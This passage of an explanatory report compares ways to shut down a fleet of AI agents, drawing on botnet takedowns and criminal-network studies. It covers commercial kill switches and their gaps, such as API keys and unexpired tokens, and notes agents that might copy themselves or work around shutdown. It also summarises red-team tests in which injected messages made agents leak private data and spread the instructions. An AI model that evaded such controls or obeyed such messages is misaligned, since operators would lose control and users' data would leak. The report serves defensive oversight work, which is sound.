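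The operators tried to rebuild at once. Bitsight saw 123 new command servers in the week of 24 March, but for months after the botnet returned, only about one server a week was active. The takedown therefore did lasting damage, although it didn't end the botnet.

Researchers described a version of Kimwolf, a related botnet, that finds its command server through a directory copied across thousands of computers, so police can't order a company to remove the server's entry (CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*). This replacement had been active since February, a month before police removed the original, though its developers may not be the people who ran the earlier botnet.

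Botnets can also grow quickly. Kimwolf's infections rose by 300% within days in October 2025, to about 800,000 devices, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets*. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Kimwolf's growth slowed somewhat after a security firm disclosed the weakness it was using to spread. Closing a recruitment route can slow a botnet's recovery even if no bots are removed.

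### Sicilian Mafia members and their syndicates

None of these takedowns compared removing hubs with removing bridge nodes. Studies of criminal networks have made this comparison, and some of them use groups that police already know.

In *Effective strategies for targeted attacks to the network of Cosa Nostra affiliates*, Musciotto and Miccichè (2022) built a network from 125 court judgements issued in Palermo between 2000 and 2014, linking two Mafia members if they were sentenced in the same trial for the same crime. According to prosecutors' records, 418 members belonged to 62 syndicates. The network's largest connected component had 193 members and 751 links. The table shows how many removals it took to reach the threshold.

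| Order of removal | Critical removal fraction | Members removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 49% | 95 |
| By degree | 19% | 37 |
| By links to other syndicates | 12% | 23 |
| By betweenness | 9% | 17 |

Targeting members by their links to other syndicates took about a third fewer removals than targeting them by degree. Targeting by betweenness worked even better, but calculating betweenness requires a map of the whole network, which took 15 years of investigations to produce. Musciotto and Miccichè argue that police can more easily find out who works with several syndicates. They later extended the method to communities found by an algorithm, with the thresholds reported earlier.

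However, as in their later study, these thresholds mark the point where the second-largest component reaches its maximum size. After 12% of the members were removed, the largest component had lost only 30 of its 193 members, compared with 21 when the same number of members were removed by degree. Police who stopped at the threshold would have left most of the network in place.

The syndicates were also unusual communities because only 23% of the links joined members of the same syndicate. That is more than chance would produce, but most of a typical member's links were still external, so ranking members by external links produced a similar list to ranking them by degree.

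Musciotto and Miccichè also cut every link between syndicates in a larger network of 276 members. This raised the number of separate pieces from 28 to 161, more than cutting the same number of links at random did. With only 62 syndicates, many of those pieces must have been fragments of a syndicate. Real syndicates probably hold together better, because the data cover about 10% of the wider Mafia network by the researchers' estimate, and members may work together without ever being convicted of the same crime.

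Communities were much clearer in a Brazilian police database. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police criminal intelligence network* (Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves, 2018) describes a connected network of 9,887 criminals and suspects with a modularity of 0.96. Removing either nearly 2% of the people, about 200, or nearly 2% of the links was enough to separate all 91 communities. When people were removed at random, it took 80% of them to do the same.

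This result is weak evidence about how to stop crime. The database connects people investigated for unrelated offences, so separating the communities could leave each criminal group free to carry on. Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves also point out that an arrest doesn't delete a person from such a network, since prisoners keep some of their relationships and may form new ones.

### When the survivors reorganise

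Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) summarises a study in which Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) allowed a criminal network to recover after each attack. They combined Dutch police intelligence from 2008 to 2012 with arrest records from the same region and selected the people involved in growing cannabis. They also mapped the roles the business needed, such as coordinators, shop owners who supply growers, and specialists who tamper with the electricity supply.

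The study simulated five ways of choosing whom to remove. Two used people's positions in the network, two used their skills and roles, and one was random. Three rules then determined how the remaining people formed new links.

None of the five strategies that Duijn and colleagues tested disrupted the criminal network effectively. Some removals made it more efficient, probably because it had been working inefficiently and had no need to reorganise until it was attacked. Attacks were more effective against recently formed networks. The researchers concluded that police need to keep intervening over a long period. They didn't test choosing targets by community, so the study doesn't show whether a network would recover more slowly after losing its bridge nodes.

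Later simulations also found that the immediate damage to a network can be a poor guide to the long-term effect. In a street gang network, removing the most central and highest-ranking members had the largest immediate effect, but the network became more compact as it recovered (*Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption*). In *The Paradox of Intervention*, van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025) modelled people who could change both their partners and their involvement in crime, and fitted the model to Dutch police data from 2006 to 2023. Arresting the people with the highest betweenness was among the most effective strategies, but the reductions in crime and in the density of links didn't last.

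These results depend on the recovery rules that the researchers chose, but real operations also provide some evidence. Van Elteren and colleagues describe Operation Venetic, which led to more than 800 arrests in several European countries in 2020. Within months, Dutch authorities reported huge drug seizures in Rotterdam, and British drug markets soon rebounded to record levels. Seizures are an imperfect measure because they also depend on how hard police search.

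Berlusconi studied a drug trafficking group that police kept monitoring for another year after arresting a key member. The arrest did not stop the group from working together, but it led the remaining members to put security ahead of efficiency.

Police may also be unable to remove people in the best order. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation on the dark web* (Requião da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated attacks on an illegal online forum with the real arrests. Fully breaking up the forum's core would have required targeting about 60% of the core users, and the actual arrests did about as much damage as random removal.

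A small takedown may need different targets from a large one. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated an online drug market with 7,295 users. Removing structurally important users worked well in large attacks, but when an attack reached only a small part of the market, removing many weakly connected users deterred more trade.

Researchers disagree about whether disruption makes a network easier to watch. Duijn and colleagues expected repeated attacks to make the cannabis network more visible over time, and so easier to infiltrate. Van Elteren and colleagues found that some interventions could increase crime while making the network sparser and less visible. Breaking up an agent fleet could also make it harder to watch if the surviving agents move to channels that nobody is monitoring.

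### Removal against repair

If the survivors can find new partners, the speed of removal matters as much as the order. Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves use τ for the time a network takes to settle after an attack. They say that if police can launch a series of attacks within that time, the network can't adapt between them, and results from static graphs should still apply. They couldn't measure τ because they had only one snapshot of the Brazilian network.

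The fleet of ten communities shows how much repair can change the comparison. Suppose an operator can stop 100 agents or cut 100 links an hour. Each hour, the fleet restores 5% of whatever is missing, and restored agents return to their old positions. Repairs will cancel out the removals once 2,000 agents or links are missing, because 5% of 2,000 is 100.

| Intervention | Removals that must be in place at once | Time without repair | Time with repair |
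| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hub removal | 4,190 agents | 42 hours | Never |
| Bridge removal, one end of each link | 1,730 agents | 17 hours | 40 hours |
| Community isolation | 2,500 links | 25 hours | Never |

Without repair, hub removal takes about two and a half times as long as bridge removal. With repair, hub removal never finishes, because it would need more than 210 stops an hour to do so. Isolation stalls with about 500 links still joining the communities, enough to keep most of the fleet connected.

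Repair therefore gives an advantage to the method with the shortest list of agents to stop, and a short list can matter even when each stop takes little effort. After finishing the list, the operator would still have to stop about 87 agents an hour to keep the communities apart.

Large simultaneous actions avoid this race. If one command stops 1,000 agents, the fleet has no time to restore the first before the last has stopped. The GameOver Zeus operation had this advantage because investigators redirected hundreds of thousands of computers in one weekend. Stopping whole communities may therefore be the fastest method if each community takes only one command to stop.

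The example assumes that repair slows down as the fleet approaches its original size. The fleet would be more dangerous if each surviving agent could copy itself. If the number of agents doubled every day, the 100 left after an operator stopped 99% of the fleet could become 10,000 again in less than a week. Preventing new copies would then matter more than choosing which agents to stop first.

### What carries over to AI agents

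Agents are probably easier to replace than criminals. Criminals have to find a new partner they can trust, while anyone with an agent's software, instructions and saved memory, and enough computing power to run it, can start another copy. In the *PANDA* system described earlier, another agent can restart a failed orchestrator's task from a saved copy.

Agents may also take over a hub's links more easily than people can. In the Brazilian network, nobody had more than 68 links. Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves attribute this partly to the limited number of relationships a person can maintain and partly to mistrust among criminals. Software has no comparable social limit. If one orchestrator stops, another could contact all its workers at once, provided it has their addresses and permission to use them.

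Skills are less likely to be scarce in a fleet of agents than in a criminal network. A cannabis grower may struggle to find a willing electrician, but agents that run on the same model can often do one another's jobs. A replacement agent may still lack access to an account, a database or a piece of equipment. Stopping an agent could therefore achieve little if its credentials remain valid.

Agents may be more vulnerable than bots to the loss of a central service. Malware on a hijacked computer can keep running after police seize its command server, and it may find a new server. But an agent needs a language model for each decision. If the whole fleet uses one commercial provider, that provider can stop the original agents and any copies that depend on its service. Fleets that run downloadable models on their own computers don't have this weakness.

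Shutting down a central registry like the Pilot Protocol's would slow repair, much as disclosing Kimwolf's weakness slowed recruitment. If many computers held copies of the registry, as they do of Kimwolf's new directory, no single owner could shut it down.

Many agent fleets, unlike botnets, also have an owner who wants to help shut them down. GameOver Zeus's operators resisted the takedown, and its victims were slow to clean their computers. A company whose agents malfunction can usually revoke their access and stop its own systems from replacing them. This advantage disappears if an attacker controls the fleet or if the agents work around the shutdown. The agents might then respond in seconds, while the criminals behind Aisuru took days or weeks to rebuild.

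Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how quickly a real agent fleet replaces lost agents or links. Without one, an operator can't tell whether a plan based on a static graph will work. The operator could estimate this speed with a controlled test on their own fleet, stopping a few agents and timing how long their work and connections take to return.

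## How could a fleet be shut down by community, and what could go wrong?

An operator could shut down a suspect community by cutting its links to the rest of the fleet, checking what still runs, and then stopping its agents. Some products can block a whole group of agents with one rule, but someone has to define the group. None of the products described below appears to infer it from the agents' messages. The method fails if the chosen group doesn't match the real community, or if the map of links is missing a route.

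### Where an operator can intervene

An operator can intervene at five points, which differ in what they act on and in what they leave running.

| Point of control | Acts on | What can carry on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credentials | One agent, or all agents with the same template or label | The program itself, and any access that doesn't need those credentials |
| Message and tool channels | Links | The agents, and links through other channels |
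| Registries | New links | Links between agents that already know each other's addresses |
| Hosting | One session, or everything on a server | Copies on other servers |
| Model access | One agent, or all agents that use the service | Agents with another source of models |

Administrators have the widest choice of which groups to shut down when they use credentials. Microsoft's Entra system issues tokens, which are temporary passes that let an agent use a company's files and services. An administrator can disable one agent's identity, disable a "blueprint" from which many identities derive, or block every agent in the organisation (Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*). Blocking every agent takes three policies: one for agents' own identities, one for user accounts that belong to agents, and one for people signing in to agents. A policy on a blueprint also covers any agents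 created from it later.

Administrators can also label agents and write policies for a label. Microsoft's example labels include "Orchestrator", "SubAgent" and "Connector", so one policy could block every orchestrator, which would remove hubs without counting links. Microsoft also suggests labels for department and data sensitivity, and describes a policy that keeps test agents away from live systems. That policy is the closest documented equivalent to community isolation, because it cuts the links between two groups and leaves both running. An operator who labelled agents by community could isolate a community with two policies, one for its outgoing requests and one for its incoming requests.

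Such policies have gaps. Microsoft says they don't apply to an agent that uses an API key (a fixed password for a service) instead of a token. If an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in person, only policies for that person apply. A policy on a blueprint doesn't cover its agents' user accounts. Entra checks policies only when it issues or renews a token, so a blocked agent may keep its access until the current token expires, although some services can end that access sooner.

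A related weakness is that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can keep using an approval that should have lapsed. Six government cyber agencies describe this in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which the US agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The agencies also warn against sharing secret keys among agents. Shared keys make shutdown harder too, because revoking one agent's key cuts off every agent that uses it.

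Other credential systems disable agents one at a time. With Okta's kill switch, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, its linked application and the associated authorisation server by hand. Stopping a community of 1,000 agents this way could take up to 3,000 actions unless someone automates them.

Channel controls cut links directly. MintMCP, a small company whose gateway passes agents' requests to software tools, offers a switch that rejects all of an organisation's requests. Open sessions fail at their next request, so the switch can work faster than waiting for tokens to expire. But it can't separate one community from another, and it doesn't affect traffic that bypasses the gateway.

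A registry controls which agents can find each other. In Microsoft's Entra registry, administrators could put agents into "collections" that restricted this. For example, agents in human resources could find only one another, and agents in a quarantined collection couldn't find any other agents (Microsoft). Each collection could hold at most 100 agents during the preview. Microsoft announced in *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026) that it would retire the administration pages for the registry and its collections on 1 May 2026. The notice doesn't name a replacement for collections.

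Hosting controls tend to be very narrow or very broad. The command in Microsoft's *Stop a session* ends one session of one hosted agent, so an operator would need a script to stop a community. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, argues that on most platforms the only option is to shut down the server environment, which also stops every healthy agent in it. MuleSoft sells an alternative, so it has an interest in describing the problem this way.

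MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch works mainly by cutting off access to models. An operator can stop a single request, session or agent, or everything in the customer's account, but MuleSoft doesn't list a level between one agent and the whole account. However, the setup instructions include a field that accepts a list of agents to block (MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*), so an operator with a community map could paste in all the members of one community.

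MuleSoft advertises that a quarantine blocks an agent at every "model proxy" (a gateway between agents and a language model). But according to the setup instructions, administrators have to add the kill switch to each proxy separately, so a quarantined agent could still get through a proxy they missed.

A "kill switch" can't always stop a chosen agent. The one described in ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* stops automatic triggers that keep launching agents on the same record, which saves money but doesn't help to isolate a community.

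### A staged shutdown

Nobody appears to have tested a staged community shutdown on a real fleet. The fleet of ten 1,000-agent communities shows how such a shutdown could work if the operator suspects a single community.

The operator should draw the map before anything goes wrong, since an incident may leave little time to do it. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI's responders must pause suspicious activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The map should show each agent's community, owner and links, and the controls that can stop it. Community labels must also be in place before a policy can use them.

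Next, the operator cuts the suspect community's links to the others. In this fleet, that means cutting 500 of the 2,500 links between communities, or applying two policies if the labels exist. The other 9,000 agents lose very little, and about 8,900 of them stay connected to one another.

Cutting the known links isn't enough if agents can find new partners. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. The researchers sent one agent a message telling it to reveal private data, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. The message reached all six agents in the test group and circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. Because each agent chose the next recipient, a map of earlier messages might not have shown the route. An operator should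 therefore also block the suspect community's access to the directory.

The operator then checks what still runs on both sides of the cut. If the suspicious activity continues outside the community, either it had already spread, the operator chose the wrong community, or the map is missing a link. If the activity stops everywhere, the community may have depended on instructions from outside. If it continues only inside, stopping the community should end it. The check also shows which useful tasks have failed and whether they can wait.

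Finally, the operator stops the agents inside, starting with any that can create new agents. A label doesn't catch new agents created without it, so a policy on the blueprint is safer where a blueprint covers the community. The operator should disable agents instead of deleting them. Microsoft describes disabling as temporary, whereas deleting a blueprint also deletes its agents, which can't be restored after 30 days.

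When each agent does harm on its own, such as by sending fraudulent emails, isolating the community first only prolongs the harm. The operator should stop the community immediately and investigate afterwards.

### Comparison with stopping hubs first

The table compares the staged method with hub removal in the same fleet. It includes a version of hub removal that stops 1,000 agents, as many as the staged method, and assumes the hubs are spread evenly over the ten communities.

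| | Isolate the suspect community | Then stop it | Stop the 1,000 best-connected agents | Hub removal to the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents stopped | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,190 |
| Stopped agents from other communities | 0 | 0 | 900 | 3,770 |
| Suspect agents still running | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 580 |
| Links lost | 2% | 11% | 34% | 84% |
| Largest connected group | 8,900 | 8,900 | 8,700 | Small fragments |
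| Time at 100 actions an hour | 5 hours | 15 hours | 10 hours | 42 hours |

If the operator has identified the right community, the staged method does much less damage to useful work than hub removal. Hub removal at its threshold stops 3,770 agents that weren't under suspicion and leaves more than half of the suspect community running. Stopping only the top 1,000 hubs has little effect on either the suspect community or the connections among the remaining agents.

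Hub removal has an advantage if the operator doesn't know where the problem is, because it needs only a count of each agent's links. At the threshold, it breaks up every community, including the malfunctioning one. An operator who isolates the wrong community leaves the malfunctioning one connected to almost all the others.

A false alarm does the least harm if the operator discovers it before stopping any agents. The operator can then return the fleet to its earlier state by restoring 500 links or withdrawing two policies, although some tasks will have missed deadlines. After full hub removal, the operator would have to restart 4,190 agents, including most of the fleet's best-connected ones. MuleSoft claims that its customers can undo a mistaken stop in seconds and return the agent to exactly its earlier state, but restoring the agent can't recover work that other agents abandoned while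 waiting for it.

Operators can reduce the chance of a mistake by first trying a policy in Microsoft's report-only mode, which shows what the policy would block without enforcing it. They should also check who is allowed to reverse a stop. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, an agent's sponsors can disable it but can't turn it back on. The log also includes a warning that disabling a blueprint in every organisation that uses it can cause agents elsewhere to fail.

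The number of agents stopped can understate the work lost. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of onboarding a new employee, which involves agents in human resources, IT and finance. If an operator isolated the IT agents, all three groups would keep running, but they could not finish the onboarding. After isolating a community, operators should therefore check whether tasks are being completed as well as whether agents are running.

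### Administrative groups and real communities

The groups that a product can stop may not match the communities in the interaction graph. Musciotto and Miccichè's study of emails at a research institution gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Choosing people by their links to other departments gave a critical removal fraction of 0.40, compared with 0.34 for communities found in the emails and 0.46 for ranking by degree. In this network of 1,005 people, using departments therefore took about 60 more removals than using the detected communities, but about 60 fewer than ranking by degree.

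The departments were also much smaller than the communities. They had 2 to 109 people each, while the largest community had around 200. Many links between departments therefore probably lay inside a single community, and removing the people with those links did little to separate the communities.

This result suggests that an imperfect administrative grouping can still be useful for choosing bridge nodes. Stopping or isolating an entire administrative group is riskier. For example, a blueprint groups agents with the same design, and a company might use one blueprint for a research assistant in every team. If 1,000 such agents were scattered at random over the ten communities, disabling the blueprint would leave about 900 agents running in the suspect community and about 8,800 connected across the fleet. If the blueprint instead covered exactly the suspect community, disabling it would stop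 all 1,000 suspect agents.

Older agents may not belong to any group that the policies recognise. Some agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools have ordinary application identities, which policies for agent identities don't cover. In September 2026, Microsoft began automatically moving one large set of these agents to the agent identity system.

Before an incident, an operator can test whether administrative groups match the real communities of agents by counting the links that leave each group. If most of a group's links go to other groups, isolating it will interrupt a lot of work and may leave the real community connected.

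### Missing links

Some rankings of agents change less than others when the map is missing links. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues tested this on a network of people who used an encryption program. They deleted links at random, recalculated each ranking and compared the new top 20% of nodes with the original top 20%. Degree and membership number (the number of communities a node belongs to) both kept more of the original list than betweenness did.

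A missing link changes the degree or membership only of nodes near it, but it can change shortest paths across the whole network, and betweenness is calculated from those paths. In 62 of the 68 cases that Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues studied, at least one of the two local measures, degree and membership, reduced epidemics as well as betweenness or better. An operator with an incomplete map should therefore be wary of betweenness, even though it did very well in tests with complete maps.

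The same study gives some reassurance that community detection does not need an exact threshold for how similar two links must be to belong to the same community. When the researchers varied the threshold near their chosen value, the list of nodes in the most communities changed little, and removing those nodes had almost the same effect on the epidemic.

Even with a good ranking, isolation can leave some links uncut. Suppose the map is missing 1% of the suspect community's 500 external links, so five remain after isolation. If a malicious instruction crosses each link with probability 0.5, it reaches about 80% of the community, and each remaining link has about a 40% chance of carrying it outside. The chance that it escapes through at least one of the five is about 92%. Hub removal is less sensitive to this kind of error, because missing 1% of links would barely affect a list of hubs.

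Real gaps in the map may also be worse than random ones. If agents exchange information through a shared file that nobody logs, the map is missing every link through that file. The message board used in the attack on Hugging Face could have connected every community, even if an operator had carefully cut the direct messages between them.

Logs from individual agents may also not show who started an exchange. In another of Microsoft Research's tests, an attacker told one agent to act as an "onboarding buddy" for a second agent and report back. The first agent wrote its own friendly questions, which contained no sign of the attacker, and the second revealed its owner's medical schedule and other private details. The researchers conclude that only someone tracing messages across the whole network could see the pattern, and they recommend recording what each agent sent and to whom.

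Maps also go out of date. Agents start, stop and change partners, and on Moltbook many accounts were visibly active for only minutes. The cyber agencies note that some agents can create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. An operator should update the map just before cutting links and again during the check.

### Small teams that disappear into larger ones

Even with every link in the map, an algorithm that maximises modularity can merge small teams that ought to be separate. This is called the resolution limit, and it follows from the formula for Q. Merging two communities raises Q if the number of links between them is greater than

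d₁d₂/2m

where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of link ends in the two communities and m is the number of links in the whole network. This is the number of links that chance would put between them. As the network grows, it falls below 1, and then a single link is enough to make the algorithm merge the two teams.

The fourteen-agent fleet has 25 links, and each team has 25 link ends, so we would expect 12.5 links between the teams by chance. There is only one, so the algorithm keeps the teams apart. If the same two teams were part of the fleet of 10,000 agents, which has 22,500 links, the expected number would be about 0.014. The single link would exceed that, so the algorithm would group the teams into one community even though the teams themselves had not changed.

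In that fleet, the algorithm would merge any two equal teams joined by one link if each had fewer than about 212 link ends, or about 47 agents. An operator might then stop 94 agents when only 47 were malfunctioning.

After isolating the suspect community and before stopping any agents, the operator can run the algorithm again on that community alone. This helps because m is smaller. For a community of 1,000 agents and 2,000 links, the limit falls to about 63 link ends, or 16 agents. Some algorithms also have a setting that favours smaller communities, but it can split real teams if set too high.

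### When some agents cost more to stop

The plans compared so far mostly treat every stop as equally disruptive, but stopping an orchestrator might halt hundreds of tasks, while stopping one of its workers might halt only one.

Ren and Antulov-Fantulin (2019), in *Ensemble approach for generalized network dismantling*, describe a version of the problem that accounts for this, which Ren and other colleagues had introduced earlier. Each node i has a removal cost wᵢ, and the aim is to find the set of nodes S with the lowest total cost,

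Σ wᵢ over all nodes i in S

that leaves no component with more than C nodes. If all the costs are equal, this becomes the usual search for the fewest removals.

Stopping a hub may not be the best choice if some agents take more effort or cause more disruption to stop than others. Suppose a coordinator has 50 links, including the only three links between its community and another. Each of the three leads to a different worker with four links. The operator can separate the communities by stopping either the coordinator or all three workers, so stopping the coordinator is better if every stop counts equally. But if each stop is weighted by the agent's number of links, stopping the workers is better, because the coordinator counts as 50 and the three workers count as 12 in total. Cutting the three links directly would be better still, if the operator can do that.

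GND, Ren and colleagues' algorithm from the *NetBreaker* benchmark, accounts for the cost of removing nodes in two steps. It first divides the network using a matrix that includes these costs, which steers the division away from high-cost nodes. It then looks for the lowest-cost set of nodes that touches every link across the division.

Ren and Antulov-Fantulin tested both ways of counting removals, equally and weighted by links, with a target of 1%. On a crime network of 754 people, the loop-breaking method BPD needed 101 removals, and GND with reinsertion needed 103. When each removal was weighted by the number of links the node still had, GND did better, removing 58.4% of the total weight compared with 59.4% for BPD. These differences are small, and BPD wasn't designed to account for weights.

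Even the best method had high removal costs. Running GND from 1,000 different starting points and keeping the lowest-cost result reduced the crime network's cost to 57%, although the best plan with equal costs per person had removed only 13% of the people. On a network of political blogs, the lowest cost was 98%. If useful work depends on links, breaking a dense fleet into tiny pieces may stop nearly as much work as shutting it all down.

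Musciotto and Miccichè's method produces equally effective removal lists, so an operator can also save money by choosing the cheapest one. But in the film actor network, the best-connected actors appeared in nearly the same positions on every list, and the actors whose positions varied most had only about two to six links. Choosing among the lists therefore helps an operator avoid a minor agent that is hard to reach, but probably not an expensive hub.

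Whether stopping an agent is worth the disruption also depends on the operator's aims. An orchestrator may be worth stopping if it is the source of the problem, even if many other agents rely on it. Stopping an idle agent causes little disruption, but the agent may not be contributing to the harm. Someone has to estimate the disruption before an incident, when it's possible to ask each team which agents it can do without.

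### Building compartments from the start

A company can make isolation easier by designing its fleet as a set of compartments with few links between them. In the cyber agencies' example of a poorly separated customer support system, an attacker takes over a scheduling component and then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because little separates them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, advises companies to limit agents' access to tools and outside systems at the planning stage. It also points out that when specialised agents divide the work, a company can give each one only the permissions it needs.

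Compartments contain a malicious instruction by themselves only if they are almost completely separate. Under the same assumptions as before, each external link has about a 40% chance of carrying the instruction out of an affected community, so the expected number of escapes is below one only if the community has at most two external links. Having fewer links does make intervention easier, since an operator can monitor two links closely and cut them in seconds, while cutting 500 might take hours.

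A gateway can have a similar effect without removing connections. If all of a community's external messages go through one gateway agent, stopping that agent isolates the community. An accidental gateway failure would also stop all cooperation with other teams. A backup gateway reduces this risk, but the operator then has to stop both to isolate the community.

Compartments hinder a fleet most when tasks regularly cross them. Reid and colleagues note that different parts of a business naturally automate their work separately, which produces compartments without much planning. But the processes depend on one another, and direct communication between the agents could make them faster. Compartments should suit the step-by-step workflows that IMDA describes, where each agent passes its output to the next, better than they suit swarms, where agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another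 as needed.

Nobody appears to have measured this trade-off by adding compartments to a working fleet. Ilami and Heydari's games suggest that splitting a group into two linked communities can lower its earnings, at least where agents can gain at the group's expense. Peigné and colleagues measured a related drawback of making agents more suspicious, which they did by adding safety instructions or false memories. They gave agents harmless but unusual requests in 5,400 trials and found that these defences tended to make the agents less willing to cooperate, although the effect varied between models.

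Compartments may partly avoid that drawback, because agents can go on trusting their own team and need to be careful only with messages from outside. They also let a company decide in advance which links matter most. For example, the HR agents might keep a monitored link to payroll but lose their links to all other teams.
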